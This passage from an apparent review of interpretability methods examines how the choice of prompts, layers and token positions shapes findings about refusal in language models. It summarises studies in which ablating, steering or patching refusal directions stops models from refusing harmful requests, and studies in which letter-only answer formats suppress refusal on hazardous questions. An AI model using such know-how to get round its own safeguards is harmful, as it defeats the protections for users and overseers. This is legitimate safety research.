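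They tentatively propose that a circuit should reach an average overlap of 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples to count as stable. Their own circuits fell well short of that on average. Part of the shortfall comes from the search method, since all of these circuits were found with gradient-based approximations. Wu and colleagues developed a more principled approximation and found that circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as under the standard method, and often more. Better approximations should therefore remove some of the variation, but not the part that also appears in the exact scores.

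The effect of a new wording also depends on what changes. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B as they rate text. Rewording the instruction changed the circuit about as much as using a new sample of prompts. When the labels that mark the parts of the prompt were also renamed, the overlap between circuits fell by a further 10 to 25 percentage points. Most readers would consider those labels irrelevant to the task.

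Larger units look more stable. In the judging study, the overlap in components stayed above 45% even where the edges between them shifted. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that two prompting styles shared on average 73% of a class of attention heads that represent the task. But stable components may not be specific to the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that circuits made of whole components were very consistent within a task, yet removing another task's circuit hurt accuracy about as much as removing the task's own. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their task but much less consistent. So if the same heads turn up under every wording, a researcher should check whether they also turn up for unrelated tasks.

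### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Different circuits can do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by varying only how common the prompt words were in the model's training data and kept the task the same. Each prompt consisted of five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The model had to continue with the target. The study used four frequency bands, matched for word length, and a fifth condition that sampled words in proportion to their frequency. Three searches per condition on each of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits.

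The circuits differed slightly by frequency. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band had an average overlap of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for two from different bands. The gap was statistically reliable in all five models but never exceeded 0.032. Most of the variation was unrelated to frequency, because the search rarely returned the same circuit twice even within one band.

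To test whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges they classed as specific to one band. Edges that did specialised work should have helped mainly on their own band. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band.

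This test may be weaker than it looks. The reported gains equal the whole gap between the common edges and the full circuit, but the paper also reports that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. The added sets therefore probably included edges shared by several bands, which would make it less surprising that they helped everywhere.

Another test avoids this problem because it doesn't use the circuits. The researchers copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activation at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions also recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in these models.

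Complete circuits transferred less evenly. In the largest model, circuits found with common words scored 72% on rarer words, while circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on common words. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for common words. The difference did not recur when they repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, where the edges again transferred broadly.

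They also checked that their method could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow two rules. The first token determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the model. In those six, the circuits for the two rules had an overlap of only 0.21, and edges specific to one rule had no effect on the other.

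The paper limits its claim to one model family, two tasks and one kind of variation. Its search keeps or drops an edge at all token positions at once, so two bands that used the same edge at different positions would look alike. The tests could also miss an advantage smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points, and the two-rule models were artificial. Varying word frequency is also a mild change. When Franco and colleagues changed the template instead, the same heads received systematically different signals.

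### The same hazardous questions in two formats

For safety behaviours, the format of a prompt can determine whether the mechanism appears. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They also tested both models on an open-ended version, which they made by removing the answer options and rewording questions that depended on them.

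The models refused some of the open questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones. To look inside, the researchers derived a refusal direction from a separate set of prompts and measured its cosine similarity with the model's activations. (A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.) These are the values at layer 11 of Llama, for questions that it refused in more than half of ten open-ended attempts:

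| Prompts | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmless comparison prompts | about 0.03 |
| Hazardous questions, multiple choice | 0.035–0.038 |
| The same questions, open-ended | 0.11–0.12 |
| Harmful comparison prompts | about 0.34 |

A team that used only the multiple-choice format would have found that hazardous questions lie close to harmless ones along the refusal direction. It could reasonably have concluded that Llama doesn't treat these questions as ones to refuse, or that the direction plays no role in them. With only open questions, a team would have found that the direction responds to hazardous content, and responds more strongly when the model refuses more often. Both teams' measurements would have been correct, and the first team would have had no sign that it had missed anything.

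The formats differed in several ways, including the options, some of the wording and the instructions. Epifantsev and colleagues tested these differences separately and found that the main cause was the instruction to reply with only a letter. When the prompt included the options but not this instruction, Llama's probability of starting with a typical refusal word was about 0.5 on questions it usually refused. Adding the instruction to either the system prompt or the user's message cut this to about 0.05. Removing the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters raised the refusal probability from under 0.01 to about 0.05. This suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing, though most of the effect remained.

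The evidence for the behavioural difference is much stronger than the evidence for the cosine gap. A cosine can fall because the part of the activation along the refusal direction shrinks or because the rest of the activation grows, and a new format could do either. The separate test of the instruction measured output probabilities, which don't distinguish between these explanations. In Qwen, the cosines for both formats were close to zero and the refused samples were small (40 and 27 questions), so the paper describes that result as only suggestive.

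### Reporting the prompts that worked

Researchers can also bias a result after collecting the prompts, by writing up only the ones with a clear explanation. Critics have long accused the field of this kind of cherry-picking. A large network contains a huge number of possible circuits, so when researchers present a few tidy ones without saying how many they inspected, readers can't tell what is typical. Cherry-picking also favours methods that do well in the best case over those that do well on average. Critics object to the choice of behaviour too, because researchers often study tasks with a solution that a person could guess, which makes the mechanism much easier to recognise than it would be for most of what a model does.

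Lindsey and colleagues are unusually open about their selection. They say their method gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they note that this is hard to quantify. The published examples are the successes, which they call "undoubtedly a biased sample", and even in these they think they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. The one-quarter figure dates from March 2025 and applies to one model and one set of tools.

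They defend the case studies as existence proofs, meant to show that a mechanism operates in a particular context. That argument is sound for such a limited claim, since one well-tested poem is enough to show that a model can pick a rhyme before it starts the line. They also ran most of their follow-up experiments after choosing the cases, and labelled the features before seeing the results of the interventions, so the results could have contradicted their interpretations, and some partly did. For instance, activating the features for unknown names did not make the model refuse to say which sport Michael Jordan plays.

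Finding a mechanism in some prompts doesn't establish how common it is. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or their dictionary of features may have lacked the right ones. The quarter of prompts where their method worked could also differ systematically from the rest. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it will tend to fail where the important step is deciding what to attend to. In one of their examples, a trick prompt got the model to start explaining how to make a bomb. The step that finally triggered a refusal seemed to depend on attention and did not appear in their graphs.

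Their work on refusal shows one way to move beyond a single case. They first traced one request, for an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which together give off a toxic gas. They then ran the method on 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when the model refused. These features fell into several loose groups, which suggested that refusal involves something more complicated than one direction. If their method found no problem in a safety audit, they would count that as only very modest evidence that the model is safe, because the method could easily have missed the computation that mattered.

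## Choosing the layers

With the prompts settled, researchers have to decide how deep in the model to look. A model with 8 billion parameters typically has around 32 layers, and some larger ones have 80. Recording activations at all of them is cheap, but labelling features or testing interventions at each one takes much longer, so many studies pick one layer and do the rest of their work there. (Papers usually number layers from 0 at the input, so layer 20 of a 28-layer model is about three-quarters of the way through.)

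### Rules for picking a layer

Many researchers use the middle layer by convention. The early layers process the meaning of the words and the last ones determine the next token, so the middle seems a natural place to find an abstract concept such as harmfulness. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested this convention with steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the model's output in a chosen way. The steering was meant to make models answer "Paris" when the right answer was London. It had no effect at the middle layer in Gemma-2-2B or OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, but it worked at layer 22 of Gemma's 26 and at layer 13 of OLMo's 16. In a small test on refusal in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, steering at the middle layer worked.

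Other researchers train a probe at every layer and keep the layer where the probe is most accurate. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) chooses a layer for refusal this way in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. *Refusal Steering* (2025) applies a similar rule to Qwen3-Next-80B, correlating each layer's reading along a refusal direction with how strongly the model refuses. The correlation peaked at 0.835 at layer 42 of 48, and *Refusal Steering* interprets this as confirmation that refusal mechanisms operate mainly in the upper layers.

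Choosing by causal effect takes more runs of the model. The researcher intervenes at each layer in turn and keeps the layer where the behaviour changes most. This method gives more direct evidence for a claim about a mechanism, since it tests whether the behaviour depends on the layer.

Researchers who work with sparse autoencoders may prefer the layer where the autoencoder reconstructs the activations best, because the features then leave out less of the model's computation. But reconstruction error is an average over all kinds of text. It can be low at a layer that plays no part in refusal, for example, and even a small error may leave out the part of the activations that matters. Often the choice is even narrower, because only a few layers of a model have a trained autoencoder.

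Some rules combine these ideas. In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) ignored the model's output so that their method would work even if a model refuses in unusual words. They looked for the direction that, when added, makes the activations on harmless prompts most resemble those on harmful ones and, when removed, does the reverse. They compared activations only in the 10% of layers where those for the two groups of prompts already differed most, assuming that these layers represent refusal most strongly. The directions they found steered refusal about as well as those from earlier methods.

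| Rule | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the stack | Nothing about the model under study | The layer that matters varies with the model and the behaviour |
| Best probe accuracy | Where information is easiest to read | The model may not use the information there |
| Largest causal effect | Where an intervention changes the output most | Noise can decide the winner, and late layers can change the output words directly |
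| Best reconstruction | How well an autoencoder captures a layer in general | A small error has no necessary link to the behaviour |

### Where a concept is readable and where it matters

Information that an early layer writes into the residual stream can stay there long after the model last uses it, so a probe may read it most easily at a layer where changing it has no effect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows this in vision models that count objects in an image. Changing the middle-layer activations at the objects' positions altered the predicted count, although a probe could barely read the count there. In the final layers, the probe could read the count well from the same positions, but changing the activations there no longer affected the prediction, probably because the model had already moved the count to a separate summary token.

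Probe accuracy may also be high at every layer, which makes it little help in choosing between them. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, a probe was over 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, yet steering at the early layers did nothing. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe scored 100% at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images, but the causal effect was concentrated around layer 5.

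Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared the two rules directly in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*. They studied three models that take text, sound and images. At each layer, they measured how well a probe could read emotions such as joy and anger, and how much steering changed the emotion of the model's reply.

| Model | Layers | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
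| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

In Qwen, steering towards joy at layer 27 raised a classifier's joy score by 0.02, the same as steering along a random direction. At layer 18 it raised the score by 0.15. To find out why, the researchers converted each layer's activations into token predictions, as if the model had stopped there. The word for the emotion ranked low among the predictions until layer 23, then jumped to the top. Steering seems to work best shortly before this point, when the activations represent the emotion but don't yet determine the output words.

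The evidence for a gap is good, but the paper's headline 26-fold difference comes from comparing steering at four layers together with steering at one. With one layer each, the difference is about sevenfold, and the confidence interval for layer 18 just includes zero. The researchers also decided in advance to count reading and steering as separated if their curves peaked at least five layers apart or had a correlation below 0.30. All three models met the first criterion but none met the second, so reading and steering do tend to rise together. In Qwen, the probe had reached 95% of its peak accuracy by layer 20, the best layer for steering. A researcher who chose the earliest layer with near-peak accuracy, instead of the peak layer, would have picked the right layer for steering in that model.

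Miao and colleagues' results on refusal, a safety behaviour, point to a problem similar to the one with emotion. They chose the layer where a probe was most accurate, steered the model towards refusal there, and counted how often it refused harmless requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 17% to 24%, while a random direction lowered it slightly. In Qwen3-8B, the refusal direction and the random direction both raised it from 6.3% to 8.9%. A combination of several features in Qwen produced a rate of 11.7%, slightly above the 9.4% from its own random control. Because they tested only the layer with the best probe, the results don't show whether the direction matters little in Qwen or the layer was wrong.

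A failed intervention at one layer can also be misleading. *Stories in Space* (2026) chose layer 9 because probes for all its concepts performed close to their best there, but steering at that layer alone did not change the model's behaviour. The effect was visible at layer 9 but disappeared within a few layers, apparently because later layers undid the change. Steering a range of layers made the effect last to the output.

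Within a layer, too, the features that align best with a probe are not necessarily the ones the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows this by breaking down a probe for true and false statements into sparse autoencoder features. Features chosen for both their alignment with the probe and how active they were changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as those chosen for alignment alone.

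To avoid the computation of steering at every layer, Billa proposes converting each layer's activations into token predictions and steering only where these are most often correct. On Gemma-2-2B, this method picked the best layer or one almost as good for four of five types of question, judged against a search of all 26 layers. For the fifth type, geography, the chosen layer gave only 0.1% of the best layer's effect. The best layers in the full search were all between 22 and 24, near the end of the model. A direction that works so late may only be promoting the answer word. That is enough to change the answer, but a researcher looking for the concept behind it might want to exclude such layers, as the best-known study of refusal did.

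### One refusal direction from many candidates

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed a refusal direction, the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts, at every layer and at every token position between the end of the user's request and the start of the reply. With 32 layers and five such positions, this gives 160 candidate directions. To choose one, they tested every candidate on harmful and harmless prompts that they had not used to compute it. They picked the candidate whose removal most reduced the model's tendency to refuse the harmful prompts, provided that it met three conditions:

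- Adding it makes the model likely to refuse harmless prompts.
- Removing it barely changes the model's predictions on harmless prompts.
- It comes from the first 80% of the layers.

They added the last condition because a direction from a late layer might only represent words such as "I", which often begin a refusal. In a 32-layer model, the condition excludes the last six layers and leaves 130 of the 160 candidates. It would also have excluded all of Billa's best layers in Gemma-2-2B, as well as layer 42 in *Refusal Steering*. Both exclusions are defensible, but a researcher who follows this rule cannot discover that refusal depends on the last fifth of the model.

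The selected layers varied widely:

| Model | Selected layer | Layers in the model | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 21 | 80 | 26% |
| Llama-3 70B | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Llama-3 8B | 12 | 32 | 38% |
| Llama-2 7B | 14 | 32 | 44% |
| Gemma 7B | 14 | 28 | 50% |
| Llama-2 13B | 26 | 40 | 65% |
| Qwen 72B | 62 | 80 | 78% |

In eight of the 13 models, the selected layer was between half and two-thirds of the way through, so a layer slightly past the middle is a reasonable first guess. But across the three sizes of Llama-2, its position ranged from 26% to 65%, so even a result from the same family is a poor guide to the exact layer. In Qwen 72B, the rule allowed only one layer above the selected one, so the cut-off may have affected the result. In Llama-3 70B, the selected direction only just met the condition on inducing refusal, scoring 0.13 against a minimum of 0, while the smaller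 Llama-3 model scored 7.68.

These numbers show the layer each direction came from, which need not be where the model computes whether to refuse. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from the whole network when they tested it, so their test doesn't show which layer's use of it mattered for refusal.

They did avoid circular analysis by using separate sets of prompts to compute the directions, select one and evaluate it. By contrast, *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) describes choosing the layer with the largest effect on the full test set. If the researchers then report the effect on the same prompts, selection inflation will make it look somewhat larger than it is. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) follows a safer procedure. The researchers chose layer 52 on two development sets, confirmed the choice on another set, and published the results of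 intervening at every depth as background, so readers can check whether layer 52 stands out.

### Several directions at the same layer

Arditi and colleagues subtract one average from another, which always gives exactly one direction per site, and their selection rule then keeps one of those directions. They found good evidence that a single direction can be enough. In all 13 models, removing it sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. But their method could not find a second direction at the same site, so it could not establish that there is only one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found 11 directions by splitting the prompts in different ways.

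Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by what they do. Adding more of a refusal direction should make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it should affect refusals while leaving replies to harmless prompts alone. The researchers started from a random vector and used gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments, until the vector had these properties. They then extended the search to sets of $N$ perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ for which every combination with non-negative weights should work as well:

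$$\mathcal{R}_N = \{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N : \lambda_i \geq 0\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

They call this region a concept cone. A one-dimensional cone is a single direction, while a cone with two or more dimensions contains infinitely many. To test each cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and measured their effect on refusal. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, across the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

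The exact number of dimensions depends on how weak an effect one accepts. The least effective sampled directions got worse as cones gained dimensions, especially in smaller models, and in Gemma 2 2B performance dropped significantly beyond four dimensions. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model supported larger cones than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, possibly because its residual stream is more than three times as wide.

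Several perpendicular directions could still belong to one mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction often weakened a perpendicular one in later layers. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if removing either left the other just as strong at every layer. Several directions passed this test, each with a larger effect on refusal than a random vector, although the effect shrank with each further direction. In Gemma 2 2B, the effects added up when the researchers removed several of these directions together. Combining difference-in-means directions from several layers brought no such gain.

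Wollschläger and colleagues found other directions at the same layer that the difference-in-means rule had picked. Arditi and colleagues had therefore chosen a good layer, but their method could return only one direction per layer. Repeating it at more layers would probably not have revealed the other directions.

The gradient search has its own bias because its training examples came from replies that the researchers had produced with the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Optimisation can also find directions that work when a researcher manipulates them but that the model rarely uses. The researchers found that specially optimised text in a prompt could weaken one of their independent directions, so an input can affect it, but ordinary requests might not.

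### Three layers, three accounts of refusal

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, separated Gemma-2-9B-IT's refusals of harmful requests from its refusals of questions about itself, such as what its hidden instructions are. At layer 20 of 42, the directions for the two kinds of refusal were about 75° apart, so they overlapped only a little. The difference-in-means direction for harmful requests had a cosine of 0.68 with the direction for refusing harmful requests and 0.24 with the direction for refusing questions about itself. The researchers read activations at the last position before the reply, although other work they cite finds harmfulness mainly at the last token of the request.

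They then removed the 250 autoencoder features most associated with each kind of refusal, at layers 9, 20 and 31. A language model rated each reply's compliance from 0 to 5. The table shows the average change in this rating when each set of features was removed, measured on the matching kind of request. It also shows what a team might have reported if it had studied only one of the layers.

| Layer | Harmful requests | Questions about itself | Likely report from this layer alone |
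|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +0.05 | +0.35 | The model's refusals to discuss itself depend on this layer, but its refusals of harmful requests do not |
| 20 | +0.85 | +0.20 | Each kind of refusal has its own mechanism, and the one for harmful requests is stronger |
| 31 | +0.75 | +0.20 | The features for harmful requests support both kinds of refusal, so the mechanism is at least partly shared |

The report for layer 31 relies on one more measurement, in which removing the features for harmful requests at that layer also raised compliance on questions about the model itself by 0.65. Doing the same at layer 20 had raised it by only 0.05.

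Khindkar and Povarova conclude that the model has two distinct circuits, because the effects follow different patterns across the layers. But the overlap at layer 31 also seems to fit an alternative in which two detectors feed one shared mechanism for refusing, since removing a shared late step should affect both kinds of refusal. At layer 9, the main features for harmful requests concerned procedures, such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions, while at layer 31 they concerned apologies and warnings. The three rows of the table therefore differ in features as well as in depth.

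Each effect comes from about 20 prompts, and the interval for the self-reference features at layer 20 runs from −0.15 to +0.55, so the difference between +0.35 and +0.20 could be noise. The size of the effect also depends on how it is measured. According to a classifier based on wording, removing these features at layer 20 cut refusals of questions about the model from 100% to 35%, far more than the compliance score would suggest. Many of the replies had changed from a flat refusal to a polite evasion and still disclosed little.

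Thirty-nine layers remain untested, including all those between 9 and 20, where the effect on harmful requests first appeared. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also examined autoencoder features at layers 9, 20 and 31. Both studies used Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders, which probably explains why they examined the same layers. If so, these layers became standard for this model because of the tools available, and agreement between the two studies would be weak evidence about the layers in between.

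### Narrowing a window of layers

Researchers can start with the whole model and narrow it down instead of picking a layer first. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this for refusal and for harmful generation, which is the ability to write a harmful answer once the model no longer refuses. For each behaviour, they had already identified a set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) whose removal from the whole model disrupted that behaviour. They then tested whether removing only those in a continuous window of layers would have the same effect.

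They first tested each half of the model. If one half was enough, they kept splitting it and testing the parts until neither part was enough, then trimmed the last part that was enough by one layer at a time from either end. If neither half was enough, they slid a window covering half of the layers across the model. If the window was enough at some position, they repeated this inside it with a window of a quarter of the layers. A window was enough if its harmfulness score, between 0 and 1, came within 0.05 of the whole model's. They decided in advance to call a mechanism localised only if it fitted into a quarter of the layers.

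| Model | Layers | Window for refusal | Window for harmful generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 11–15 (16%) | 2–17 (50%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 48 | 24–29 (12%) | None up to half of the layers |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64 | 40–46 (11%) | None up to half of the layers |

Refusal narrowed to between five and seven layers in all three models. The window for Llama-3.1-8B includes layer 12, which Arditi and colleagues' rule had picked in the closely related Llama-3 8B. Two quite different methods identified the same part of the network, so it is a good place to begin a study of refusal. Harmful generation did not narrow in this way, so a study of a few layers would probably miss most of what it depends on.

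The search stops once it finds one window that works, so it may miss others. The pass mark of 0.05 is roughly one standard error, so chance can decide close cases. For example, the first half of Llama missed the mark for harmful generation by only 0.01.

The researchers also chose the weights differently for the two behaviours. For refusal, they used an earlier method, which removes about 2,600 times as many weights as their own method does for the same behaviour. For harmful generation, they used their own method, which removes about 0.001% of the model's weights or less. Removing weights from a few layers might be enough to disrupt refusal partly because the earlier method removes so many from each layer. A fairer comparison would use the same method and remove similar numbers of weights for both behaviours.

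The results for harmful generation show that researchers who examine only a few layers can miss an effect. In Llama, removing the selected weights from every layer cut the harmfulness score from 0.67 to 0.35. Removing them from the most effective eight-layer window that the researchers tried cut it only to 0.61, so a team that had studied only those layers could easily have concluded that the weights hardly mattered.

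## Choosing the token positions

The residual stream has a separate vector at every token of the prompt, and each generated token adds another. A 50-token prompt in a 32-layer model already gives 1,600 combinations of layer and position. Many studies of refusal read activations only at the last token of the prompt.

### Why researchers read the last token

Attention heads can only use information from the current and earlier tokens, so the last token is the only one that can draw on the whole prompt. The model also predicts the first token of its reply from the vector at that position. Arditi and colleagues used this to measure refusal without generating a reply, by adding up the probabilities of the tokens that most often begin a refusal, such as "I". *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) still takes its refusal direction from last-token activations.

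The last token is also convenient because it is the same in every prompt. Chat software wraps each request in a template, a fixed set of tokens that mark who is speaking. Here is the end of the lock-picking request in the format of Qwen2.5, with positions counted back from the end of the prompt:

| Position | Token | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| −7 | "lock" | Request |
| −6 | "?" | Request |
| −5 | Marker that ends the user's turn | Template |
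| −4 | Line break | Template |
| −3 | Marker that starts a new turn | Template |
| −2 | "assistant" | Template |
| −1 | Line break | Template |
| +1 | "Sorry" | Reply |

By position −6 the model has processed the whole request, and the template adds five more positions before the reply. A study that examines only position −1 can miss a judgement that the model forms at −6 or while generating the reply. It can also attribute a computation at −3 to position −1, because attention may have copied the result forward.

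### Harmfulness and refusal at two positions

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the request with the last token of the whole prompt (−6 and −1 in the table) in chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. They had noticed that the models refused far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request were missing, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens.

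That observation is weak evidence by itself. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports the same drop in two models but attributes it to the unfamiliar format, since chat models rarely receive a prompt without its template. It does find that refusal features are most active on the template tokens, possibly because harmful words earlier in the prompt activate them there.

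Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so an activation that separates the two groups could represent either harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore collected harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At each token position, they found the centre of the activations for refused harmful requests and the centre for answered harmless ones, then checked which centre the exceptions were closer to.

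| Request | At the last token of the request, closer to | At the last token of the prompt, closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that activations at the end of the request grouped by harmfulness, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model refused. It also covers the other template tokens and the tokens just before them. The last token of the request was the only position where harmful requests the model accepted and harmless requests it refused were both grouped by harmfulness in every model, so a researcher who read a neighbouring token could have missed the pattern.

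Zhao and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the grouping at the end of the prompt. The model's classification of the request as harmful or harmless might have changed by then, and its response might have followed from the new classification. To test this, they computed a harmfulness direction, which is the difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless groups at the last token of the request, and a refusal direction from the last token of the prompt. In Llama 2, they found a cosine of only about 0.1 between the two directions.

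Adding either direction to a harmless request made the models refuse it, so the researchers could not distinguish the two by counting refusals. They then asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, the model replied "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For their example request to make a bomb, the model replied "Certainly", and either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed this to "No". The refusal direction seems to favour "No" whichever answer is correct, which fits a direction that promotes refusing words better than one that represents harm.

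The refusal direction may not represent a decision to decline. In the comments on an online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that a model that replies "No" has answered the question rather than refused it. One of the researchers replied that the term "refusal direction" mainly described the direction's effect, and that the direction might work in a shallow way, by making refusal words more likely.

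A team that read only the last position could easily confuse harmfulness with refusal. On ordinary prompts, it would find one direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and also controls refusal, and it might conclude, as earlier researchers often did, that this direction represents harmfulness. If the model then answered a harmful request, the activations at the last position would resemble those for a harmless one. The team would report that the model had not represented the request as harmful, when it had done so five tokens earlier and answered anyway.

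This matters for monitoring. Zhao and colleagues built a detector based on how the model itself groups harmful and harmless requests. In Qwen2, it was 75% accurate on harmful requests disguised by persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. That was one of the detector's best results. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the token position, because that would require testing the same detector at the last token of the prompt.

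### Position or contrast?

The two directions might differ because the researchers compared different groups of prompts, not because they read different token positions. In their conference slides, Zhao and colleagues describe the harmfulness direction as a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, and the refusal direction as a contrast between accepted and refused prompts. The grouping experiment avoids this problem because it used the same two reference groups at both positions.

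Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a more direct test in *HARC*, where they describe Zhao and colleagues as having used the same prompts for both directions. For their own test, they computed both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, so only the position differed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions were most alike around layer 12, moved apart in the later layers, and were nearly perpendicular at layer 27. Qwen-2.5-7B showed a similar pattern. Changing only the position can therefore change the direction, by an amount that depends on the layer.

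Earlier studies also located refusal around layer 12 in Llama 3 models of this size, so a team working near that layer might compare the two token positions, see little difference and conclude that the choice of position didn't matter.

The separation in the late layers may also have a less interesting cause. Late activations increasingly reflect the next token, which is a template marker at the end of the request and the first word of the reply at the end of the prompt. Chua and colleagues' comparison can't establish which direction represents harmfulness, because the model probably refuses nearly all of their harmful prompts. Identifying that direction still depends on the exceptions and the question about harm.

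### Turning a refusal off and on

Template tokens can affect refusal as well as carry information about it. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) steers eight models that refused more often when text was inserted at the end of a request. Subtracting a direction at only two positions at the end of the prompt undid between 41% and 92% of the increase. Random directions of the same size changed the refusal rate by at most two percentage points.

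In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how many positions it takes to turn a refusal off or on. They gave Qwen2.5-7B questions with two options, A and B. One version of the prompt told the model to answer, and the other told it to withhold the answer for safety reasons and output "REFUSE". The researchers copied the whole residual-stream vector at chosen layers and positions from one run into the other.

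Releasing the answer took one position. When they copied position −1 from the answering run into the refusing run at layer 22 or 26, the model gave the correct answer every time, although half of the replies still contained refusal wording. Restoring the refusal took more. These are the results of copying from the refusing run into the answering run at layer 16:

| Positions copied | Replies that answer | Replies that refuse |
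|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 0% |
| −1 and −2 | 17% | 66% |
| −1 to −3 | 0% | 84% |
| −1 to −4 | 100% | 0% |

A team that copied only position −1 could conclude from the first experiment that this position controls refusal, and from the second that it cannot produce a refusal. In this template, −2 and −3 are the word "assistant" and the marker before it, so the extra support came from the template rather than from a word such as "withhold". The researchers don't know what information these positions carry. One plausible reason they matter is that the model keeps attending to them as it writes, and a patch at −1 leaves them unchanged from the answering run.

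In the last row, adding position −4 to the patch eliminated the effect, so patching more positions does not always make the effect stronger. The researchers did not test combinations such as −1, −2 and −4, which might have explained why. The layer also matters, since copying positions −1 to −3 at layer 22 produced refusals only 17% of the time.

When the second prompt told the model to give the wrong letter instead of refusing, a patch at one position worked in both directions, so the asymmetry was not a general effect of overriding an instruction. Liu and colleagues also measured how often the model's internal scores favoured the correct letter, and report 100% after releasing the answer against 50% after trying to suppress it. The refusing run itself scores 50%, as would a patch that transferred the refusal perfectly, so this comparison is weaker evidence for the asymmetry than the generated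 replies are.

Patching one position was also enough to make Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and two Gemma 4 models answer instead of refusing, but it restored a refusal at most 17% of the time. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, patching one position did not change the replies in either direction.

All these refusals followed an explicit instruction, so they may not work like refusals learned in safety training. The researchers therefore repeated the test in Qwen2.5-7B on 66 harmful requests that were more natural. At layer 16 the gap was modest: patching released an answer 64% of the time and restored a refusal 45% of the time. At layer 22 the figures were 62% and 2%.

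### Decisions spread over the reply

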